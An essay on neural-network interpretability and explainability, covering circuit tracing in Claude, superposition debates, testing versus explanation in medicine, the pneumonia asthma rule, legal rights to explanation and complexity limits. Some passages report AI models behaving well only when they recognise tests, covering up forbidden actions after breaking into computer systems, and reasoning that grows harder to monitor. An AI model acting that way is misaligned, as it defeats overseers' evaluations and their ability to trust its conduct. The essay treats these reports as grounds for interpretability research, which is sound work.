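A detector for harmful requests doesn't need to explain how the model reaches its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) addressed that question by tracing how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another.

The researchers first trained a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the model's layers of hidden units compute, so that the calculation passes through readable features. For one prompt at a time, they worked out how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the next word, and drew the results as a diagram of features joined by arrows. They removed the weakest connections, grouped similar features by hand, and then changed features in the original model to test whether the diagram predicted the effect.

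For example, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed the model reaching the answer, Austin, in two steps, though it could in principle have memorised the whole fact. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is very strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, much stronger than any saliency map can offer.

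Another case shows that a model's description of its own methods can be wrong, which is why it is still worth looking inside. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one.

The researchers wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The diagram included whatever the readable features failed to reproduce as unexplained error. The method also took as given which earlier words the model's attention mechanism drew on, so it could not explain answers that depended mainly on that selection. A short prompt could take a person several hours to analyse.

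Success on a quarter of prompts is respectable for a new method applied to a model that people actually use. It is limited as an answer to the black box problem, though, because nobody can tell beforehand whether the method will work on a given prompt.

### What the laboratories say about their own models

The companies that build the models were saying much the same in public. Anthropic introduced its interpretability research by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its briefing *Unlocking AI understanding* compares the field to neuroscience, which is nowhere near explaining the brain.

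In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that for decades most people had thought it impossible to understand what happens inside these models, and he credited Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to do so (Amodei, 2025). He was hopeful, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also wrote that outsiders are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

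*The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) questions such admissions, arguing that the industry benefits from an air of mystery because it makes products seem more impressive than they are. Salvaggio writes that people know in general how language models work, and that the public most needs to see the training data, the hidden instructions and the design decisions, all of which companies could publish now. He is right that much of the secrecy is a choice. But he also accepts that the connections inside the network are a mystery, and publishing the training data would not by itself have revealed the two steps from Dallas to Austin. The figures in the research papers are also better evidence than a chief executive's statements, since a company trying to cultivate mystery would have little reason to publish the quarter of cases it could explain.

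Yudkowsky and Soares compare neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. The comparison is a useful reminder of what fully understanding a program ordinarily means. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, a range so wide that it mainly reflects their pessimism.

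### Successes without full understanding

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic, arguing that more than a decade of effort suggests this kind of research might never have practical uses. There are now several good counterexamples, though none involves understanding a whole model.

One example of reverse engineering came from Transluce, an independent laboratory. In late 2024 people noticed that language models tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had already recorded which texts most strongly activated each unit in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When Llama compared the two numbers, some of the most active units were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing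 those units made the model answer correctly. Yudkowsky applauded when he saw the demonstration, although he and Soares point out that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

A more consequential case arose when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well as a result. Researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the rate then rose to roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been different again, but looking inside the model had shown that the ordinary test result was wrong.

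That account comes from Google DeepMind's team, who used it to explain why they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for AI safety, working on them with whatever method works, and measuring progress on them.

### Are the units readable after all?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish the idea of superposition, argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. He had worked with Olah on the first published example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to store information about cars among units that detect dogs. When he looked again, he found that nothing later in the network read that information back out. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

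He also retrained the old image network in which researchers had found the most confusing units. He kept its size and training pictures but added newer design features, and 99–100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. For language models, he explains units that seem to have several jobs differently: each new job grows out of an earlier one. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit would think the jobs were unrelated, because the connection between them is in the unit's history.

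In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function (counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately), another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of units interpretable on its most generous measure. Sparse autoencoders were built to separate unrelated functions mixed together in single units. If he is right, few units mix functions this way, which might help to explain the autoencoders' disappointing results.

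The two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Cammarata says the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what qualifies as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), an early reply, praised the work and a companion study by the same company, Goodfire. The companion study found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activity in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The reply added that nobody knows whether the findings hold for the leading companies' unpublished designs. It also noted that the field's original purpose included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Researchers name units using texts already run through the model, so a name could fail on new input. The cube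 module in TbD-net, the network that answered questions about coloured shapes, failed in this way: it worked well until someone showed it a cyan cube.

### The change of aim at Anthropic

Anthropic's team had pursued complete reverse engineering for longer than most. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but that over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

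Some of the new work investigates what was happening inside Claude and other AI models when they broke into real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in the middle of a model into the concepts it represents there. It uses the same kind of gradients as a saliency map, averaged over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into groups and discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

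Lindsey gives another reason for urgency. Until recently, people could learn a lot about a model from its answers and written reasoning without knowing anything about its internals, but this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

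## The view that a tested network needs no explanation

Researchers who work on rule extraction, attribution and reverse engineering assume that someone should explain what a network does. Several prominent researchers disagree. They think people should trust a network if it has a good record, as they would a drug or an experienced doctor, and that insisting on explanations could keep useful systems from people who need them.

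### Skills that people cannot explain

In a 2018 interview with Wired, Geoffrey Hinton said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work, because people can't explain most of what they do either. He gave the example of an employer who chooses between candidates partly on gut feeling and has to make up a story when asked for reasons. Hinton wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, using experiments to find out whether a system is biased or is likely to kill fewer people than a person would.

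He also argued that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. This is a good reason not to expect a short account of everything a network does, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining particular mistakes. Some mistakes have short, useful explanations. For example, Pomerleau's driving network swerved at a bridge because it relied on grass and the bridge had none.

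Yann LeCun compared neural networks with medicines in *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), a panel at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Drug companies test a new medicine in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Nobody needs to know how the medicine works; aspirin went on sale in 1899, but its mechanism remained unknown until the 1970s. LeCun has kept to this position, telling the cardiologist Eric Topol that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is" in a conversation reported in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*.

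*My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun's written reply to another speaker at the 2017 conference, adds that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines, for instance, came before thermodynamics. That dispute was about theories of how networks learn, but the same history suggests people can use a particular network safely before anyone understands it.

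Many examples from medicine support this view. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century without being sure why it works. A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Doctors may also harm patients by choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, because they will miss more cases of disease.

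### One standard for people and machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, applied the comparison with people to regulation. A House of Lords committee had recently called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks. Zerilli and colleagues replied that people don't meet this standard. Judges may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of a witness's credibility, so that part of the reasoning goes largely unreviewed.

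Committees are not necessarily better, because their members may accept poor reasons. Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to go first.

They still supported a right to an explanation, but thought it should provide the sort of reasons people give one another. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a record of her brain activity would be no use to them. Similarly, a car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

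In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. A hospital whose doctors can't explain their decisions might reasonably want to buy software that can. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

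People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, and hospitals and courts have ways of guarding against tired doctors and prejudiced judges. But nobody would have guessed that a bird classifier relied on traces of image compression. And a fault in a widely used network affects every user at once. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions, so the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. This principle is sensible, but it would still demand a lot from a network that makes important decisions about millions of people.

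### The Swedish mammography trial

The best recent evidence that an opaque system can help patients comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

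| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancers missing from the second row are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Out of every 1,000 cancers, screening with AI would find about 67 more. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

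The researchers got these results without needing to know why the program gave one mammogram a 10 and another a 9. The trial is convincing because they measured what happened to women when clinics used the program, and followed them for about two years. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that the improvement was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, so the overall result doesn't seem to hide a failure in one of those groups. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using an opaque program to assist radiologists and provides much less evidence about letting one work alone.

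### The asthma rule

A Pittsburgh project from the 1990s makes testing look less reassuring. Researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results, to predict who would die. The researchers split the records at random, then built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

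One of the eight was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. It did well on the test, where only two of the roughly 870 patients it ranked safest died. But Cooper and colleagues listed its black-box nature as a weakness, because it was hard to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

Another method produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. On one of the project's data sets, the program also learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia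 straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The asthma rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received extra care and survived more often, the network might recommend sending them home too. Nobody could find such patterns by inspecting the network's 600 weights. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models, such as logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of the patient's details. The logistic regression model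 had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

It isn't clear how much accuracy the researchers gave up. Caruana and colleagues report that the network scored 0.86 on one data set and logistic regression scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point over the range that mattered. The popular story that doctors turned down a far better network therefore depends on one data set and on an account from 2015, although Caruana had worked on the original project.

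Caruana and colleagues also trained a new readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It has a separate curve for each fact about the patient and ten charts for pairs of facts, and it adds up the values from them. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients with no blood urea measurement also seemed safer, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

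These findings make the earlier caution look justified, although nobody has shown that the old network had learned these particular patterns. They also show that readability has limits, since the original team had readable models and still missed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. People notice a rule that contradicts common medical knowledge more easily than one that seems slightly odd. Sacrificing accuracy may also have been unnecessary, since Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as equal to the best networks of the 1990s on these data.

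### Why an ordinary test would miss the problem

A test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule. Suppose that the true death rates were as follows. (The figures are invented.)

| | Deaths with usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Other patients | 11% | 13% |

A model that predicts 5% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the rest will match the hospital records, even those it has never seen, because the asthmatic patients in the test also went to intensive care. A model that predicted 25% for asthmatic patients would look badly wrong. Caruana notes in his lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that models score better on the test when they learn such patterns.

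The test measures

P(death | patient's details, usual hospital care)

whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | patient's details, care at home)

More hospital records cannot show how the same patients would have done at home. The doctors on Ambrosino and colleagues' project wanted about 99% of the patients whom a model rated low-risk to survive. One set of rules achieved that, with 15 deaths among 1,521 such patients, but all of them had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues stated that they were assuming such patients would do equally well at home, and planned to check this with data that included people treated there.

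Someone who shares LeCun's view can fairly reply that the researchers used the wrong test and needed a better one. Caruana's slides partly support this reply. The unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, and becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it to choose the care. On this view, companies should test a system for the exact decision it will inform and forbid other uses until they have tested those too.

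For pneumonia, a suitable test would resemble the Swedish trial. Researchers would randomly assign patients to doctors who receive the model's advice or to doctors who don't, and compare deaths in the two groups. Cooper and colleagues said they would prefer such randomised trials. A trial could reveal whether the advice harmed asthmatic patients, if enough of them took part and researchers analysed their results separately.

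That is harder for small groups. Suppose one pneumonia patient in 500 is pregnant, and a trial enrols 10,000 patients, half of whom have doctors who receive the advice. That half would include about ten pregnant women. If bad advice raised their risk of death from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 60% chance that all ten survived, and the researchers would probably see nothing wrong. Even simpler comparisons need many patients. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish the error rate of logistic regression from that of another model.

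The trial also poses an ethical problem, because researchers would discover the fault through the deaths of patients. Developers can reduce the danger by first recording a model's advice without showing it to doctors, and then letting doctors overrule it. But somebody must still judge that a system is safe enough to try on patients, and the Pittsburgh researchers were not willing to make that judgement about a network they couldn't read. A readable model also makes a trial more useful. Researchers who have seen the asthma rule know to recruit enough asthmatic patients and report their results separately.

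### When the law requires reasons

Even the best trial measures how well a system performs across many people. Someone turned down by a bank may want to know the reasons for that one refusal, perhaps because the bank's records contain a mistake. American and European laws give people rights in such cases that a good test record can't satisfy.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. This duty dates from the 1970s, applies to neural networks as much as to any other method, and remains in force in December 2026. It is fairly modest, because a lender may name "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against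 the applicant. Lenders can use attribution scores to choose the reasons, but any fault in those scores will then affect which reasons the applicant is given.

European law requires more than testing for certain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A business that wants to protect trade secrets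 must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by altering the data and running the model again, without looking inside it. The explanation would resemble the one about night driving that Zerilli and colleagues recommended. So a company may be able to comply with the ruling while its network remains a black box, but showing that the network is accurate isn't enough.

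The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by people with the help of AI. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by such a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Its starting date was 2 August 2026, but its practical effect in December 2026 is uncertain. In November 2025 the European Commission moved to postpone until December 2027 the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk, and a lender or employer could argue that the right has no effect without those rules.

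Women in a screening programme like the Swedish one would not gain this right, because the list leaves out software that reads medical images. The list does include systems for sorting emergency patients, so it might well cover a modern version of the pneumonia network.

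## Can a description of a network be both accurate and short?

The EU Court of Justice wants companies to explain the procedure they actually used, in a form that customers can follow. With a neural network, those demands may conflict. Mantas and colleagues drew this choice between accuracy and clarity from Zadeh's principle about complex systems. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the same choice for present-day models, stating that a completely accurate explanation would be as opaque as the model itself and that a simplified one must be partly false.

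Some networks have descriptions that are both accurate and short. The rule "at least one, but not both" is much shorter than the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network, and it gives the right output in all four cases. Researchers disagree about whether large networks trained on real data have descriptions like that.

### Matching the network or matching the truth

An "accurate" description could match what the network does (fidelity) or what is true in the world (accuracy). Zhou found that the two conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, and a small calculation shows how much increasing one reduces the other.

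Suppose a network answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 10 of them wrong. The rules correct c of those errors but get b of the network's right answers wrong. As percentages, their fidelity is 100 − b − c and their accuracy is 90 − b + c.

| What the rules do | c | b | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the network exactly | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Correct six errors | 6 | 0 | 94% | 96% |
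| Correct every error | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Correct six errors and add four | 6 | 4 | 90% | 92% |

Each corrected error raises accuracy by one point and lowers fidelity by one. The two figures add up to 190 − 2b, so their total can't exceed 190. Rules that are always right can also have the same fidelity as rules that are wrong eight times in a hundred, as the last two rows show.

Zhou ran into this problem with one of his own methods. One setting gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse. He concluded that the choice depends on whether the aim is to find good rules or to explain the network. For example, someone whom the network wrongly refused a loan wants to know what led to the refusal. Rules that correct the network's error would give the right decision but wouldn't explain the refusal.

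The dilemma therefore disappears once researchers decide what the rules are for. It is also unrelated to the length of the rules, since a short set could in principle copy every answer a network gives, including its mistakes.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, one of the designers of concept whitening, made a more general case against explaining black boxes in 2019. Explanations of them, she wrote, "must be wrong". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

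1. An explanation with perfect fidelity gives the same output as the network for every input.
2. Anyone who had such an explanation could use it and throw the network away.
3. If people could also read it, the network would not really have been a black box.
4. So a readable explanation of a real black box must disagree with it for some inputs.
5. Users cannot tell in advance which inputs those are, so they can't trust the explanation, or the network either.

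The argument is weakest where it claims that a network with a readable equivalent was never a black box, because somebody has to find the equivalent first. The twelve numbers in Gallant's small expert system amount to three rules that give the same conclusion in all eight cases, but the rules are hard to see until someone works them out. After that, nobody needs the numbers, as Rudin says, and this is surely a success for the explanation. To conclude that the explanation "must be wrong", Rudin also has to assume that the network has no short equivalent, which is the point in dispute.

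*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contains a weaker version of the argument that avoids this assumption. In that version, people cannot trust an explanation if it differs from the black box "often enough", and how often it differs can be measured. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong one time in ten. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks about as often.

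An explanation can also mislead people when it agrees with the model. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model to the program's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* objects that a variable can matter in the explanation model without mattering in the black box, because variables are often correlated. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the records, so ProPublica's model could have used race in place of some complicated function of the other two. A close match to the COMPAS scores would not have revealed this. The objection that an explanation may not be faithful to how the model works is much harder to answer than the claim that every explanation must disagree with its network somewhere.

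Rudin proposes using readable models for important decisions. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. In Zhou's terms, this is a search for good rules, and it leaves COMPAS itself unexplained. That would not be a problem for Rudin, who wants courts to stop using it.

### Simplification in science

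Philosophers replied that some of the best explanations in science are also wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats the particles as if they never interacted, which is false. A more exact equation adds corrections for the interactions:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

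Here B, C and so on are numbers that depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, they come to about 0.02%. Leaving them out therefore tells a student that interactions between molecules make hardly any difference under these conditions. At high pressure these interactions matter, and physicists use another law.

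Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that methods such as LIME work in much the same way. LIME's weighted sum is nothing like the network it describes and sometimes disagrees with it, but it can still identify the inputs that made the difference. On this view, understanding requires neither perfect fidelity nor a similar method of calculation. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) likewise holds that how closely a model must fit its object depends on what people want it for.

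Sullivan agrees that a false explanation can be a good one but thinks this has to be shown in each case. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. One influential account of simplification in science permits distorting only things that make no difference to the result. Sullivan applied that standard to the leading attribution methods, and to explanations that give the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and found that they often failed to meet it.

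The driving network ALVINN illustrates both sorts of simplification. "It relies on the patch of grass at the side" leaves out nearly all of the 3,994 weights, yet it explains the swerve at the bridge. "It follows the edge of the road" is just as short and would fit nearly every mile of the training stretch, where the grass and the edge moved together, but it fails at the bridge, where a driver most needs a warning.

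The comparison with physics becomes less reassuring because engineers know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure, while a loan officer with a list of LIME scores seldom knows where those scores stop applying. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that approximate models are extremely useful to experts who know where they break down, but may give other people false assurance. So the philosophers have a good answer to the complaint that explanations are wrong somewhere, but a much poorer one to the complaint that nobody knows where. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* more or less accepts this, because it defends simplified explanations only when researchers have set limits on them and tested them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that such explanations provide only a weak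 form of understanding, a grasp of some connections without a true account of why the model behaves as it does.

### How short an exact description can be

Information theory offers a precise version of Rudin's argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with the model on some input. If the explanation agreed on every input, it would compute the same function with a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

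This limit depends on the function, not on how many numbers the network uses to compute it. For example, training could produce a network with a million weights that only checks whether its first input is on, and a few words would describe that network exactly. Rao's theorem also doesn't establish how often a shorter explanation is wrong, which might be once in a billion cases.

Rao also shows that for functions whose output never changes abruptly, the length of the explanation needed for a given margin of error can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Recording such a function at ten settings of each input takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Not every such function is this hard to describe, since a weighted sum of twenty inputs needs only twenty weights. Explanations that cover only inputs close to one case can be far simpler, which helps to explain the appeal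 of LIME.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that also takes account of how well the model performs. Apart from some small terms, it is

average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

with everything measured in bits. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right output, so it is low for a good model. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. A completely faithful explanation would let a reader reconstruct the model's probabilities, and a short code could then single out the right output. The explanation and the code together would amount to a program for producing that output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one.

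Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who want good performance in a complex setting and readable explanations must give up complete faithfulness. But the inequality does not always require this. If the right output takes 10,000 bits to specify and the model's surprise is 2,000 bits, the explanation of how the model responds to that input needs at least 8,000 bits, which is about 1,100 characters, or one long paragraph. A yes-or-no output takes hardly any bits to specify, so the inequality puts practically no limit on how short the explanation can be, and a lender could not cite it as an excuse for not explaining a loan decision. As Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, the inequality also covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't apply to an explanation that is right 99% of the time.

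### Hard to find and hard to check

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. Learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard too, so the difficulty isn't specific to networks.

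In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how hard it is to answer particular questions about a model's output. They considered models with on-or-off inputs and a yes-or-no output. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision diagrams (including trees) | One weighted sum | ReLU networks |
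|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs reverse the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs whose values guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the output? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

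The labels in the table mark problems that have no fast general method if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved. On that assumption, networks do worse than decision diagrams on all four questions, or at least no better than single weighted sums, which fits the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and their own results are a reason for caution, because finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard for decision diagrams even though people generally consider trees readable.

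These worst-case results imply that no method can quickly answer such a question for every network, though it may be easy to answer for many of them. Small questions are also manageable. Trying every change to one or two of 30 inputs takes 465 runs of the network, while trying every change to ten of 960 inputs would take more than 10²³.

Short explanations can exist despite this hardness, but it may prevent people from confirming one they have found. Suppose an analyst guesses that a lender's network rejects everyone who has both a low salary and a past bankruptcy. If she is right, that is an exact and short explanation of those rejections. To be certain, she has to show that no combination of the other inputs would lead to an acceptance, and no known method does that quickly for all networks.

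### The case that large networks have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave a reason to think that networks are hard to describe both accurately and briefly because of the world they learn about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how it worked.

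Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to write a short recipe for Go, and none is known. A few principles help a beginner, but however many are added, those left out still contain a lot of useful information. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that performs as well as people do must store a great many of them.

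They also note that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the shrunken networks were unreadable. A few quantities such as temperature can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past states. Brain cells, by contrast, are not interchangeable, and some of what they store goes back to birth. The units in a trained network are arguably not interchangeable either, since each has its own weights.

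This is a persuasive argument against a short description of everything a large network does. The figure of 100,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only what certain methods had achieved by 2019, and a shorter description may be possible. Training can even make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that for a long time seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly does well on new ones. Its shortest known description typically gets shorter at the same time.

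A long description can be easy to use. An encyclopaedia contains many facts that follow from no general principle, but a reader who wants to know about balloons needs only one entry. If a network's description were like that, its total length would hardly matter to someone asking about one output. So it may be more useful to ask whether researchers can divide a network into parts that people can read separately.

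### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train networks that divide in this way. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so this training discourages the kind of spreading that made earlier attempts at rule extraction fail.

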